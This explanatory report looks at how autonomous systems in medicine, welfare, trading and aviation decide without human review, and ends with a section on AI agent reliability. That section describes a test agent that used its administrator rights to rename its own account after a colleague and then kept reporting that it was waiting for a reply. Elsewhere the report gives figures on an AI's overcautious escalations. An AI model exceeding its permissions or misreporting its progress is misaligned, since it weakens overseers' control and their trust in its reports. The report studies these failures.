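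The main trial before authorization involved 900 patients. IDx-DR flagged 87.2% of the people who had the disease (its sensitivity) and cleared 90.7% of those who did not (its specificity). *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) gives the trial's targets as 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. Both results were higher, although the 95% interval for sensitivity, 81.8% to 91.2%, extended below the target.

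Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, of whom 100 have the disease. At the trial's rates, the software flags 87 of them and misses 13. It also flags about 84 of the 900 healthy people, so only about half of the 171 referrals are necessary. Of the 829 people it clears, 13 (1.6%) have the disease.

Whether 13 missed cases are acceptable depends on what would have happened without the AI. If only half of the 1,000 people would have visited a specialist, even a perfect specialist would have found only 50 cases. The AI finds 87, but this helps only if the patients then go to their appointments. If half of them don't go, specialists will see about 44 people with the disease, fewer than the 50 they could have seen without the AI.

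Attendance therefore matters as much as accuracy. In the ACCESS randomized trial (2024), young people with diabetes were more likely to see an eye specialist after autonomous AI screening in primary care than after a standard referral. Hanhart and colleagues put the increase at 23%. Screening also reduces the number of appointments needed, from 1,000 to 171 in this example.

The manufacturer reports that more than 1,000 clinics now use IDx-DR. A pooled analysis of autonomous systems found a sensitivity of 87.7% and a specificity of 90.6%, almost the same as in the original trial. In a Thai national program, AI screening reached a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.4% over 7,651 examinations. The Thai figures measure the AI's accuracy on everyday images and don't show that the program could safely run without clinicians.

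Poor photographs are a bigger problem in practice than you would expect from these percentages. The software cannot grade 12% to 43% of images taken without drops to widen the pupil, compared with 3.4% when staff use the drops. If the clinic in the example refers everyone with an unusable photograph, it will send about 270 to 530 people to a specialist instead of 171. Accuracy can also fall when a clinic uses a different camera from the one in the tests.

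Hanhart and colleagues point out that most evaluations measured accuracy rather than whether patients kept their sight. A clear result also does not rule out eye diseases that the system was not designed to detect.

### Sorting normal chest X-rays

In screening programs, radiologists spend most of their time on X-rays that show nothing wrong. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies of AI that could remove these images from the radiologist's queue. On average, the AI sorted 42.3% of images by itself. Its pooled sensitivity was 97.8%, so it wrongly cleared about 2 in every 100 abnormal images.

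The 42.3% figure weights every set of images equally, whether it contained 810 images or 1.3 million. The AI sorted about 77% of the 2.9 million images overall. In nine of the studies, researchers ran the AI on existing images, so those results show what it could have cleared, not what hospitals let it clear.

Clearing normal images is a much narrower task than diagnosis. To diagnose a patient, a radiologist has to identify what is wrong, where it is and how urgently it needs treatment. The sorting system only decides whether a radiologist needs to look. It can clear the images it rates most likely to be normal and leave the rest, including the difficult cases, to the radiologist.

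In a South Korean study of health checks by Yoo and colleagues, 650 of 5,887 X-rays were abnormal. The AI cleared 2,526 images, including 18 abnormal ones, and passed the other 3,361 to a radiologist, including more than half of the normal images. Passing on so many normal images would be a poor result for a diagnostic system, but radiologists would have read them anyway without the AI.

Low specificity also makes it easier to reach high sensitivity. In a Danish study by Plesner and colleagues, the AI flagged 99.1% of abnormal X-rays, compared with 72.3% in radiologists' reports, but it also flagged 72% of the normal ones. Over-flagging is useful in a system that only clears images, but it means the comparison doesn't show that the AI was better at diagnosis.

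Subramanian and colleagues found a sensitivity of only 66.7%, much worse than the average. They tested an AI on just over a million X-rays in India. It cleared 99.8% of them but missed 1,011 of the 3,033 abnormal images. Because abnormal images were so rare, 99.9% of the images it cleared were normal. A hospital that looked only at that figure would not notice that the AI had missed a third of the abnormal images.

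The only large study under real-world conditions took place in Russia and covered 575,549 X-rays. The AI sorted 54.8% of them, missed 290 of 260,348 abnormal images and cut costs by 43.7%. Vasilev led both this study and the review. In the review's data, the AI raised no false alarms among 315,201 normal images, so the readings used to check the AI may not have been independent of it.

Vasilev and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence as low because five of the 11 studies had a high risk of bias and the results varied widely. They still conclude that the technology is ready for clinical use, which seems premature on this evidence. They also suggest having two AI systems read every image, which they expect to eliminate clinically significant errors. That would work only if the two systems never missed the same serious abnormality, but different AI models often make the same mistakes.

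### Messages from Medicaid patients

Basu and colleagues tested whether AI could recognize a hazard, such as an overdose or a pregnancy complication, from one text message. They used 2,000 real messages from patients in three states who were covered by Medicaid, the American public health insurance program for people with low incomes. Three physicians labelled each message without seeing the AI's answer, and 165 messages contained a hazard.

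Basu and colleagues required both sensitivity and specificity to be at least 80% for use without a physician, a benchmark they based on the IDx-DR trial. None of the 13 systems met it, nor did any of the 217 combinations in which systems voted or the 156 in which one system checked another. The best-balanced combination had a sensitivity of 68.5% and a specificity of 57.5%.

Well-known language models missed most of the hazards in the real messages, even though they were instructed to err on the side of caution. GPT-5.5 recognized 32%, Claude Opus 4.7 30% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%. On 41 messages that physicians wrote for comparison, GPT-5.5 recognized 85% of hazards and Claude Opus 4.7 about 81%. When the researchers also gave the models similar, correctly labeled messages, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 recognized every hazard in the physicians' messages but only 26% and 22% of those in the real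 ones.

A developer who tested only on the physicians' messages could therefore have concluded that the models were almost ready. The patients used simpler language, and 59% of their messages contained colloquial expressions, compared with 20% of the physicians'. Basu and colleagues suggest that these differences in language explain the gap, but they did not test this by rewriting the same messages in both styles.

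They also tried a more cautious approach, similar to the one for X-rays. The AI cleared messages flagged by at most one of the 13 systems, and a clinician would read the rest. The table compares the results with those for eye screening and X-rays.

| Task | Share of all cases with a problem | Share the AI cleared | Share of cleared cases with a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye screening (the example above) | 10% | 83% | 1.6% |
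| Chest X-rays (South Korean study) | 11% | 43% | 0.7% |
| Medicaid messages | 8.2% | 12% | 4.1% |

Overall, 11% of the X-rays had a problem, compared with 0.7% of those the AI cleared. Messages the AI cleared were still half as likely as messages overall to contain a hazard, and 10 of the 244 cleared messages did. Clinicians would still have to read 88% of the messages.

Basu and colleagues did not compare the AI with the medical assistants and care coordinators who usually read such messages first. These staff might also miss many hazards, so the study doesn't show that the AI is worse than the people it would replace. But the three physicians generally agreed about which messages contained a hazard, which suggests that a trained reader could recognize most of them. The AI also had only one message to read and could not ask the patient questions.

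### Utah's prescription pilot

An AI that renews prescriptions can ask questions, and a clinician has already chosen the drug and dose. In January 2026, Utah announced a 12-month pilot in which the company Doctronic would use AI to renew prescriptions (Deseret News, 2026). State and federal laws don't technically allow AI to handle prescriptions. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Utah waived these requirements and that the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

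The patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The AI checks an electronic prescription network for a more recent dose, then asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent illnesses. It either sends the pharmacy a 30-, 60- or 90-day renewal or refers the request to a physician.

The AI cannot start a new drug, change a dose, or renew injections or controlled substances. The roughly 190 drugs it can renew range from vitamins to antidepressants and blood thinners, so the possible harm from a wrong renewal varies greatly.

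The pilot uses staged autonomy. The stages come from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which officials and the company signed in October 2025.

| Phase | Cases | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Every decision, afterwards |
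| Three | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

Under the signed agreement, the figure of 250 refers to patients across all drugs, and physicians must review every decision in phase two. Some accounts describe these stages differently. JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* refers to the first 250 renewals in each drug class, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians will check only 10% of cases in phase two. The state can amend the agreement in writing.

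The first difference matters because the drug list has at least nine classes, including heart drugs, mental health drugs and blood thinners. If 250 patients are spread across all the classes and each renews one drug, each class gets an average of at most 28 cases. Under the other reading, which requires 250 renewals per class, the AI would need more than 2,000 renewals before it could act alone in every class.

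In phase one, a physician approves renewals before they go out. From phase two, no physician does, but a pharmacist sees that the renewal came from an AI and can send it to a physician. The decision is not fully autonomous by the strict definition, even in phase three, because the pharmacist could stop it.

### The first five months

In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of these recommendations. It escalated the other 28%, and physicians considered 31% of those escalations overcautious. For every 1,000 requests, physicians did not agree with about 65 renewal recommendations and considered about 87 escalations overcautious.

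A physician who did not agree with a renewal asked for more information, and a second physician reviewed the case. Of the renewals the AI recommended, 97% were approved by at least one physician. This method favors the AI because only cases in which the first physician hesitated got a second opinion. A second physician might have objected to some of the renewals that the first one approved.

The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the company benefits when they agree with the AI. They were also reviewing the AI's recommendation rather than deciding independently, which makes automation bias more likely. They judged each renewal on the information the AI had collected, so if it failed to ask about a symptom, they might not have known that anything was missing.

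Utah has since begun an independent review, according to Fierce Healthcare. In its *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also considered whether to require access to patients' existing health records, which could reveal facts that a patient forgot or chose not to mention.

Before the pilot, Doctronic claimed that its treatment plans matched physicians' plans 99% of the time. The figure came from a company study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the AI and the physician agreed on the main diagnosis in only 81% of cases. The study didn't test renewals, so it was weak evidence about them.

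### What 250 patients can show

About three months after the launch, the state had received no reports of serious harm, according to *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a web page about the pilot by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. When its AI and physicians disagreed, Doctronic rated the cases as no more than "minor-to-moderate risk". Testers who tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, but the office concluded that harm to ordinary users was unlikely.

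Because physicians approved every renewal, the absence of serious harm reflects their work as well as the AI's. Even if the physicians found no serious error in the AI's own recommendations for any of the 250 patients, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 3/250, or 1.2%, by the rule of three. At that rate, 10,000 renewals would include 120 serious errors. For a drug class with 28 cases and no serious errors, the rate could be as high as about 11%.

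Another 1,000 patients without a serious error would lower the overall limit to 0.24%. Phase two could therefore provide much better evidence than phase one, but its patients would bear more of the risk, because they might already be taking the drug when a physician found a mistake.

The monthly sample in phase three would be slow to detect rare errors. Suppose the AI renews 1,000 prescriptions a month and makes serious errors in two of them. A physician who checks 5% to 10% of the renewals would find, on average, one serious error every five to ten months. Patients and pharmacists could report errors sooner, but only if they recognize them.

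These calculations also assume that the system doesn't change. After seeing how many escalations were overcautious, Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's chief executives, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That could spare patients unnecessary delays, but part of the safety record would then come from a more cautious version of the AI than the one making later decisions.

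### The medical board's objections

On 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the pilot. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system was in use. It argued that every renewal requires a clinical decision, because a dose may need adjusting or a new drug may interact with the old one. Without this assessment, patients could stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

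State officials refused the next day. They replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that the pilot already met the standard of care because a physician was approving every renewal. They added that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that the state could cancel the pilot at any time. Doctronic also emphasized physician oversight in its statement to Fierce Healthcare for *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic*.

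This is a good answer about phase one, but the board's main concern was renewal without a physician's assessment, which would begin in phase two. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, similarly warned that human review would become episodic. For the later phases, the state relies on the AI's questions, automatic escalation, reviews after the fact and required clinician visits at regular intervals.

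The two sides also seem to be comparing the AI with different kinds of human care. The board describes a physician who reassesses the patient at every renewal. Doctronic claims in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If that is true, an AI that asks about side effects every time might be more thorough than usual practice, even if it is worse than a careful physician. The published results don't include an error rate for ordinary renewals, so they can't settle this.

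They also do not show how many patients would otherwise have run out of medicine. The pilot could reduce harm by preventing such gaps, but after three months the state had no robust evidence of benefits. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) points out that more convenient renewals could have a drawback, because some physicians use an expiring prescription as a reason to bring patients in and may then find other health problems.

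It is also unclear how easily a patient could get compensation for a wrong renewal. Under the agreement, patients keep any legal remedies against Doctronic, and the company must protect the state from claims. The licensing authority also agreed not to take action against physicians merely because their names appear on the AI's renewals. But Doctronic's terms of service disclaim liability for the system, according to Stanford Law School. The manufacturer of IDx-DR, by contrast, accepts contractual liability for diagnostic errors, which Hanhart and colleagues call exceptional.

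### The latest stage

Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in phase one, so all the published results come from renewals that a physician had to approve. None show how the AI performs without that approval. The state and the medical board have since formed a joint working group. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) also lists pilots by three other companies: Legion, Nolla and August AI.

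The agreement with Doctronic lasts 12 months from signing, so it expires on 24 October 2026 unless the state extends it for up to another year. If the company took seven months to enrol 250 patients, it would need more than two years at the same pace to enrol the next 1,000.

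## Case reports from government, finance and aviation

Most of the systems in this section followed fixed rules and did not learn from examples. They are relevant because they acted on a large scale or within seconds, with little or no human review. Two made findings against people who had claimed benefits, one traded shares, and two could take control of an aircraft from its pilot.

### Robodebt

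Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government ran a scheme that became known as Robodebt to find and recover overpaid social security benefits. Benefit rates depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office only had totals for longer periods. The system divided each total evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported. If the person didn't explain the difference, the system calculated a debt.

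This goes wrong when income is uneven. Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 from July to December, then loses her job and claims benefits until the end of June. She correctly reports no income for those 13 fortnights. If the tax record shows only her total income and lists her as employed all year, the system spreads the total evenly, at A$1,000 a fortnight. She then appears to have hidden A$13,000 of income while claiming benefits.

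*Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), a report by Australia's acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, describes a similar case. A complainant known as Ms H left a job in November 2010, but the tax record showed her working there until the following June. She received a debt notice for A$5,874.53. When she objected, a compliance officer reviewed the case and also wrongly concluded that she had worked there all year. A debt collector demanded the full amount before the department reduced the debt to zero.

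Human review therefore did not always help, and the bad rule was in use before the software was ready. From July 2015, staff applied the new approach by hand to 100,000 cases. The automated version started with 1,000 cases in July 2016 and expanded fully that September. Automation made the rule far more harmful by removing the limit on how many people the department could pursue. Staff had previously investigated the 20,000 or so cases a year they considered riskiest, but the department expected about 783,000 for 2016–17.

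The department also shifted work onto the public. It had used its legal powers to get pay records from employers, but now expected people to find their own payslips, in some cases from six years earlier, although the tax office told people with simple tax affairs to keep records for only two years. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes a later public inquiry's finding that, in the automated phase, there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating the debts or notifying people of them.

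Nobody measured the system's error rate. Critics put it at about 20%, the share of people contacted by the department who turned out to have no debt after they explained the discrepancy. Glenn rejected that description because these people had received only a request for information, and the figure had been about the same when staff did the work. His objection is fair, but the 20% leaves out anyone who never replied and received a false debt. The department told Glenn that it had not modelled how many debts were likely to be too high.

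Glenn concluded that the debts were accurate given the information the department had at the time. But the system went wrong because that information was incomplete, so checking the debts against it could not reveal the problem. An auditor can confirm that software followed its rules without noticing that the rules are wrong.

The government later admitted in court that it had no proper legal basis for debts that relied only on averaged income. According to the judge, Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, it unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Some of these people did owe money. The department recalculated some debts from better evidence and found that the person owed at least as much as it had collected.

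### Why Robodebt took so long to stop

Robodebt lasted more than four years even though its fault was not hard to discover. In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the social services department warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to the cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would not change. By the end of 2016 the scheme faced heavy public criticism, according to a summary of the report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, but it continued for almost three more years.

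People who appealed could win without changing anything for anyone else. A tribunal rejected averaging in numerous cases, but the government kept using it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a system for alerting senior officials to tribunal cases that raise important legal issues. It also recommended publishing the tribunal's significant first-instance decisions on social security, which would help other people use them.

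The earlier simple model of common-mode faults assumed that an agency repairs a fault as soon as it finds it. Robodebt shows that the time between discovery and repair can be longer than the detection lag. A weekly audit would have done little good if the officials who received its results were determined to continue the scheme.

### What repayment could not undo

Financially, Robodebt was largely reversible. By June 2021 the government had refunded A$707.9 million, about 94% of what it had collected, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), which summarises an earlier settlement. The government could refund the money because its records showed who had paid and how it had calculated each debt.

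But many people had gone without the money for years, and some had suffered serious anxiety. People told the court they felt ashamed at being branded welfare cheats. AAP's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that two mothers whose sons died by suicide after receiving Robodebt notices took part in the legal action. The newest settlement allows claims by people who developed a psychiatric illness after someone close to them died, if a Robodebt materially contributed to the death.

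That settlement, which Beach approved in June 2026, provides up to A$475 million in compensation. Many people can take a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750, or choose an individual assessment, which could bring more. The last individual payments are due by the end of July 2028, 13 years after the scheme began. Beach wrote that no amount of money could adequately compensate for the suffering.

Robodebt was also supposed to provide most of the A$1.7 billion in savings expected from a package of measures over five years. According to AAP, it has instead cost the government more than A$2.4 billion.

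### Michigan's unemployment-fraud system

Michigan made a similar mistake with MiDAS, the computer system that handled its unemployment insurance. From late 2013 to mid-2015, the system flagged 53,633 cases of fraud. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the state reviewed some of these cases and found that 93% of those it reviewed were wrong.

A later batch of reviews gave a much lower figure. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) reports that the agency re-examined 14,454 cases and overturned 6,872 of them, or 47.5%. The two rates probably describe different groups, since the 93% applied to cases that the computer had decided (Associated Press, 2017). If all 53,633 cases resembled one group or the other, between about 25,000 and 50,000 findings would have been wrong.

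Averaging was again a major cause. The agency had spread a worker's wages evenly over a three-month period in 72% of the cases it overturned. If a man earned $6,000 in the first six weeks of a quarter, then lost his job and claimed benefits for the other seven, averaging would make it look as if he had earned about $460 every week, including the seven in which he reported no work. The US Department of Labor later prohibited the agency from using this method to establish that someone had worked while claiming benefits.

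The agency reversed these decisions unless the employer supplied wage figures for each week, which were often difficult to obtain. Some of the people it cleared may therefore have broken the rules, but the agency no longer had evidence that they had. The 47.5% is a reasonable measure of how many findings the agency could not support, but an imperfect measure of how many people were innocent.

Neither percentage is an error rate for all of the system's decisions. If the system had handled a million claims and its only mistakes were 50,000 false findings of fraud, its overall error rate would be 5%, even though more than nine in ten of its fraud findings were false.

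In August 2015, after almost two years, the agency stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases. The 93% figure became public 16 months later. In August 2017, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) announced refunds of more than $20.8 million, which could not undo the time people had spent under suspicion of fraud.

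The system remained in place after the automatic decisions ended. Dale (2023), the agency's director, wrote to the state's auditor that work on a $78 million replacement had begun only the year before.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

A faulty benefit system can run for years before anyone stops it, but a faulty trading system can ruin a company in a morning. Knight Capital, an American broker that handled about 10% of US share trading at the time, lost more than $460 million on the morning of 1 August 2012. This account comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the SEC, the US financial regulator. Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying its findings.

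Knight's software split each customer's order into smaller orders and sent them to the market. One part of the program, which Knight stopped using in 2003, had counted the shares bought or sold and stopped sending orders when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the software and did not check whether the old code still worked without it.

Starting on 27 July 2012, Knight installed new code to replace the old. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. The new code used a setting that had previously switched on the old code, so any order that reached the eighth server with this setting would start the old code, which no longer stopped when it should.

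At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, some early orders caused an error, and an internal system began e-mailing staff about it. It sent 97 e-mails that named the old code before the market opened at 9:30. Staff could have used that time, almost an hour and a half, to prevent the loss, but Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and employees generally did not read them when they arrived.

At 9:30 the eighth server began sending orders over and over. The other seven were working correctly. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but this information never reached the software on the eighth server. Senior employees soon saw a large position building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but the screen they were watching didn't show it, and exceeding it did not stop any trades. The screen also fell behind as the number of trades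 grew, so its figures were wrong.

Knight had no written procedure for an incident of this kind. Its technology staff tried to find the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, which activated the old code on those as well, so all eight servers now had the fault.

Knight stopped the orders about 45 minutes after they began. By then, 212 customer orders had led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 1,500 trades a second. Knight had unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of some shares and sold about $3.15 billion of others, and it lost more than $460 million on these positions. The trades also moved the market, so other investors got better or worse prices than they otherwise would have. The price of 37 stocks changed by more than 10%.

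Requiring a person to approve each trade would not have been practical at this speed, and the people watching the system made the fault worse. An automatic limit would have been much more useful. Knight could have compared the number of shares leaving the system with the number customers had ordered, or stopped all trading when its position passed a fixed amount. If the losses had built up evenly, stopping after one minute would have limited them to about $10 million. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

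Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when it mistakenly used data from a weekend test in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. It changed the system involved but did not ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. The penalty for Knight's poor controls was $12 million, according to an SEC press release (2013), much less than the later fault had cost.

### Two systems that could overrule a pilot

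Automatic systems have both caused and prevented aircraft crashes. Boeing added a system called MCAS to the 737 MAX because the position of the aircraft's larger engines affected how it handled when its nose was high. MCAS pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings activated it soon after take-off on a Lion Air flight and an Ethiopian Airlines flight. MCAS contributed to both crashes, which killed 346 people.

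The US Air Force's automatic ground-collision avoidance system, which entered service on F-16 fighters in 2014, takes control when a pilot is about to fly into the ground. Pilots can become disoriented or concentrate on a target for too long, and hard turns can make them faint. In 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a steep turn and his aircraft dived. The system rolled it upright and pulled it out of the dive. The Air Force credits the system with saving at least ten pilots.

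| | MCAS before the crashes | Ground-collision avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Information used | One of the aircraft's two angle sensors | The aircraft's position and motion, compared with a stored map of the terrain |
| Limits on authority | Could push the nose down again and again | Makes one recovery manoeuvre, then returns control |
| What pilots knew | Manuals did not explain it before the first crash | Pilots know what it does and can override it |
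| Testing | Did not include a false sensor reading and the alarms it would cause | Included flights aimed at terrain on purpose |

MCAS relied on a single sensor, so a fault in that sensor could make it push the nose down in ordinary flight, even if the pilots had made no mistake. They could raise the nose again with a switch, but MCAS could push it back down five seconds after they released the switch. On the Lion Air flight this happened more than 20 times.

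Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognize the problem and switch off the motor that MCAS used. American accident investigators found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests included the unwanted movement but not the false reading that could cause it. That reading also set off other cockpit warnings. Pilots therefore had to find the right response while several alarms were going off, and before the first crash they did not know that MCAS existed.

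A human override could work, but not reliably. The crew on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight had the same fault, switched off the motor and landed safely. The Ethiopian Airlines pilots also switched it off, as Boeing had advised after the first crash, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the control surface by hand. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

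The Air Force system acts only at the last moment, when the pilot would otherwise probably hit the ground, so it has an easier standard to meet than flying better than pilots in general. Its designers also prioritised avoiding harm and not interfering with the pilot over preventing collisions. An unnecessary activation usually causes an unwanted climb, whereas MCAS pushed a passenger aircraft towards the ground when it activated unnecessarily.

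This difference does not mean that letting software overrule the pilot always makes aircraft safer or always makes them more dangerous. Boeing later changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to act only once each time they showed a high angle. It also limited the system's strength so that pilots could overcome it by pulling back on the controls. MCAS can still act without a pilot's approval, but a single false reading can no longer make it push the nose down repeatedly, as it did on those two flights.

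### The cases compared with the four conditions

The table compares each system with the four conditions in the claim that AI should sometimes decide alone. The last column gives a further safeguard, whose absence caused much of the damage.

| System | Fewer errors than people | Logs | Explanation people could check | Reversible | Further condition missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Not measured | Yes | No | Most of the money, not the other harm | A duty to stop using a rule after tribunals reject it |
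| MiDAS | Not shown, and most reviewed computer findings were wrong | Enough to review cases | Unclear | Money only | Regular checks of fraud findings by someone outside the system |
| Knight Capital | Not measured | Yes, but staff ignored the warnings | Not in time | No | An automatic limit on trading |
| Original MCAS | No | Yes, on flight recorders | No | Not after a crash | A second sensor and a limit on repeated action |
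| Ground-collision avoidance | Yes, when the pilot is about to crash | Yes | Yes | Yes, the pilot takes back control | None obvious within its narrow task |

None of the four systems that failed met all four conditions, so these cases do not disprove the claim. But they show how easily people can think a condition is met when it isn't. A debt seems more reversible to a department that can issue refunds than to someone who has borrowed money to pay it. Agency staff can find it just as hard to notice that a decision hasn't been explained. In the Parliament of Australia's *Challenging debts*, a person with a Robodebt of A$3,154.11 called the figure "remarkably precise" but could not find out how the department had calculated it.

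Every case had logs, but they prevented little of the harm. The missing safeguards in the last column would have taken effect earlier or forced someone else to act.

We cannot use case reports to estimate how often automated systems fail, because investigators examine systems that have gone badly wrong, not those that work well. To calculate a failure rate, we would need to know how many similar systems exist and how long they have run without a serious fault. The Air Force's saves have the opposite problem, because people report rescues that succeeded. Ten rescued pilots are good evidence that the system can prevent a crash, but we cannot tell from them what share of such crashes it prevents.

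## Unauthorized actions by AI agents

Robodebt could only claim debts, and MCAS could only push an aircraft's nose down. Each system could do so few things that a tester could have looked for its errors beforehand. An AI agent can choose any action its software tools allow, so its worst error may be one that nobody thought to test for.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company. Its task was to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was stored, copy the code and start a server. The agent had administrator rights on the company's chat system and used them to rename its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question to a different colleague and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. When the run ended after 22 minutes, the agent had not copied any code or changed its account name back.

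A test would record this run as a failure because no server was running at the end. But few testers would think to check whether the agent had changed the company's list of users. If the agent had found the code some other way, the same test would have recorded a success.

### What counts as an error

Wang and colleagues distinguish between completing a task, completing it within the rules and stopping safely without completing it. Suppose one refund agent pays the right amount but also reads the customer's private messages, while another passes the complaint to a clerk because it is unsure. A test that scores only the result would rank the first agent higher.

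Counting errors per action causes a different problem, because mistakes make a run longer, which can lower the error rate. If an agent takes one harmful action in a 20-step task, its error rate is 5%. If it also makes 60 useless attempts, the rate falls to 1.25%, although the agent did the same harm and worked less efficiently.

According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), most agent failures are benign but some are catastrophic, so evaluators should examine the whole run. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that safety-critical industries set target probabilities for catastrophic failures. Setting these targets for agents is difficult because engineers first need to know which failures to consider.

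In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that nobody can list all of an agent's possible failures, because developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions. An agent that picks one of ten tools at each of 20 steps can follow 100 billion billion different sequences, not counting the different inputs it could give each tool, so testers can try only a tiny fraction of them.

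### How small errors compound

If an agent gets each step of a task right 99% of the time, it will complete a 100-step task 37% of the time (0.99^100). To complete 99% of such tasks, it could fail on only about one step in 10,000.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that any error ruins the task. But agents can notice and repair mistakes. If the agent repaired half its errors, it would complete 61% of the 100-step tasks, and if it repaired nine in ten, it would complete 90%.

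The agents that Wang and colleagues studied often missed chances to correct errors. In 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, the original error typically occurred about a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence of the error before the task failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A problem was flagged in 31% of runs, but no response removed the error.

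These figures don't show how often agents repair their mistakes, because the sample excludes runs that succeeded. An AI model annotated the runs, although the researchers compared its labels with human ones where they could.

Some failures came from the software around the agents. In 26 of 58 runs of one system, a content filter stopped the agent in charge, but the software still issued a final answer that no agent had written. An evaluator who counted only wrong answers would have blamed the agents. Wang and colleagues found these cases by searching the text of the logs, so this result doesn't depend on the AI annotator.

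### METR's reliability gap

METR, an organization that tests AI agents, measures how success falls as tasks get longer, with length defined as the time a human expert needs. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it is expected to succeed 80% of the time. Neither horizon measures how long an agent can work alone.

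| Model from Anthropic | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, on an older set of tasks | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 hours 59 minutes | Just over 1 hour |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | Over 16 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes |

The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, and those for Opus 4.6 come from an analysis by METR (2026). The results for Mythos Preview come from abstatisticalconsulting's *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

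Opus 4.6's 50% horizon is about 11 times as long as its 80% horizon. The ratio was between 4 and 6 for the models in METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

Part of the recent gap comes from the curve that METR fits to the data. Opus 4.6 sometimes failed very easy tasks, which made the curve flatter. When METR counted every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 and the 80% horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours, so the ratio between them was only about 4. But the failures on short tasks were real, and they matter to anyone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised.

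Even 80% reliability is far too low for most decisions that nobody reviews. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because this would require many more tasks, and very short ones. Extending the two curves for Opus 4.6 to 99% gives a horizon of less than half a minute with the original data and about five minutes with the altered data. These estimates are unreliable, but they show how little a 12-hour horizon reveals about high reliability.

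### Does the risk rise during a task?

Toby Ord suggested in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that an agent might have a roughly constant risk of failure for each minute a human would take to do the task. Under this model, the 80% horizon is always about a third of the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon for Opus 4.6 would be nearly 4 hours, much longer than the measured value.

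Ord later concluded that the risk probably falls as a task goes on, but *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that time-horizon curves cannot establish this. Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and the hard ones cause most of the early failures. This can make the risk appear to fall even if it is constant or rising within each task.

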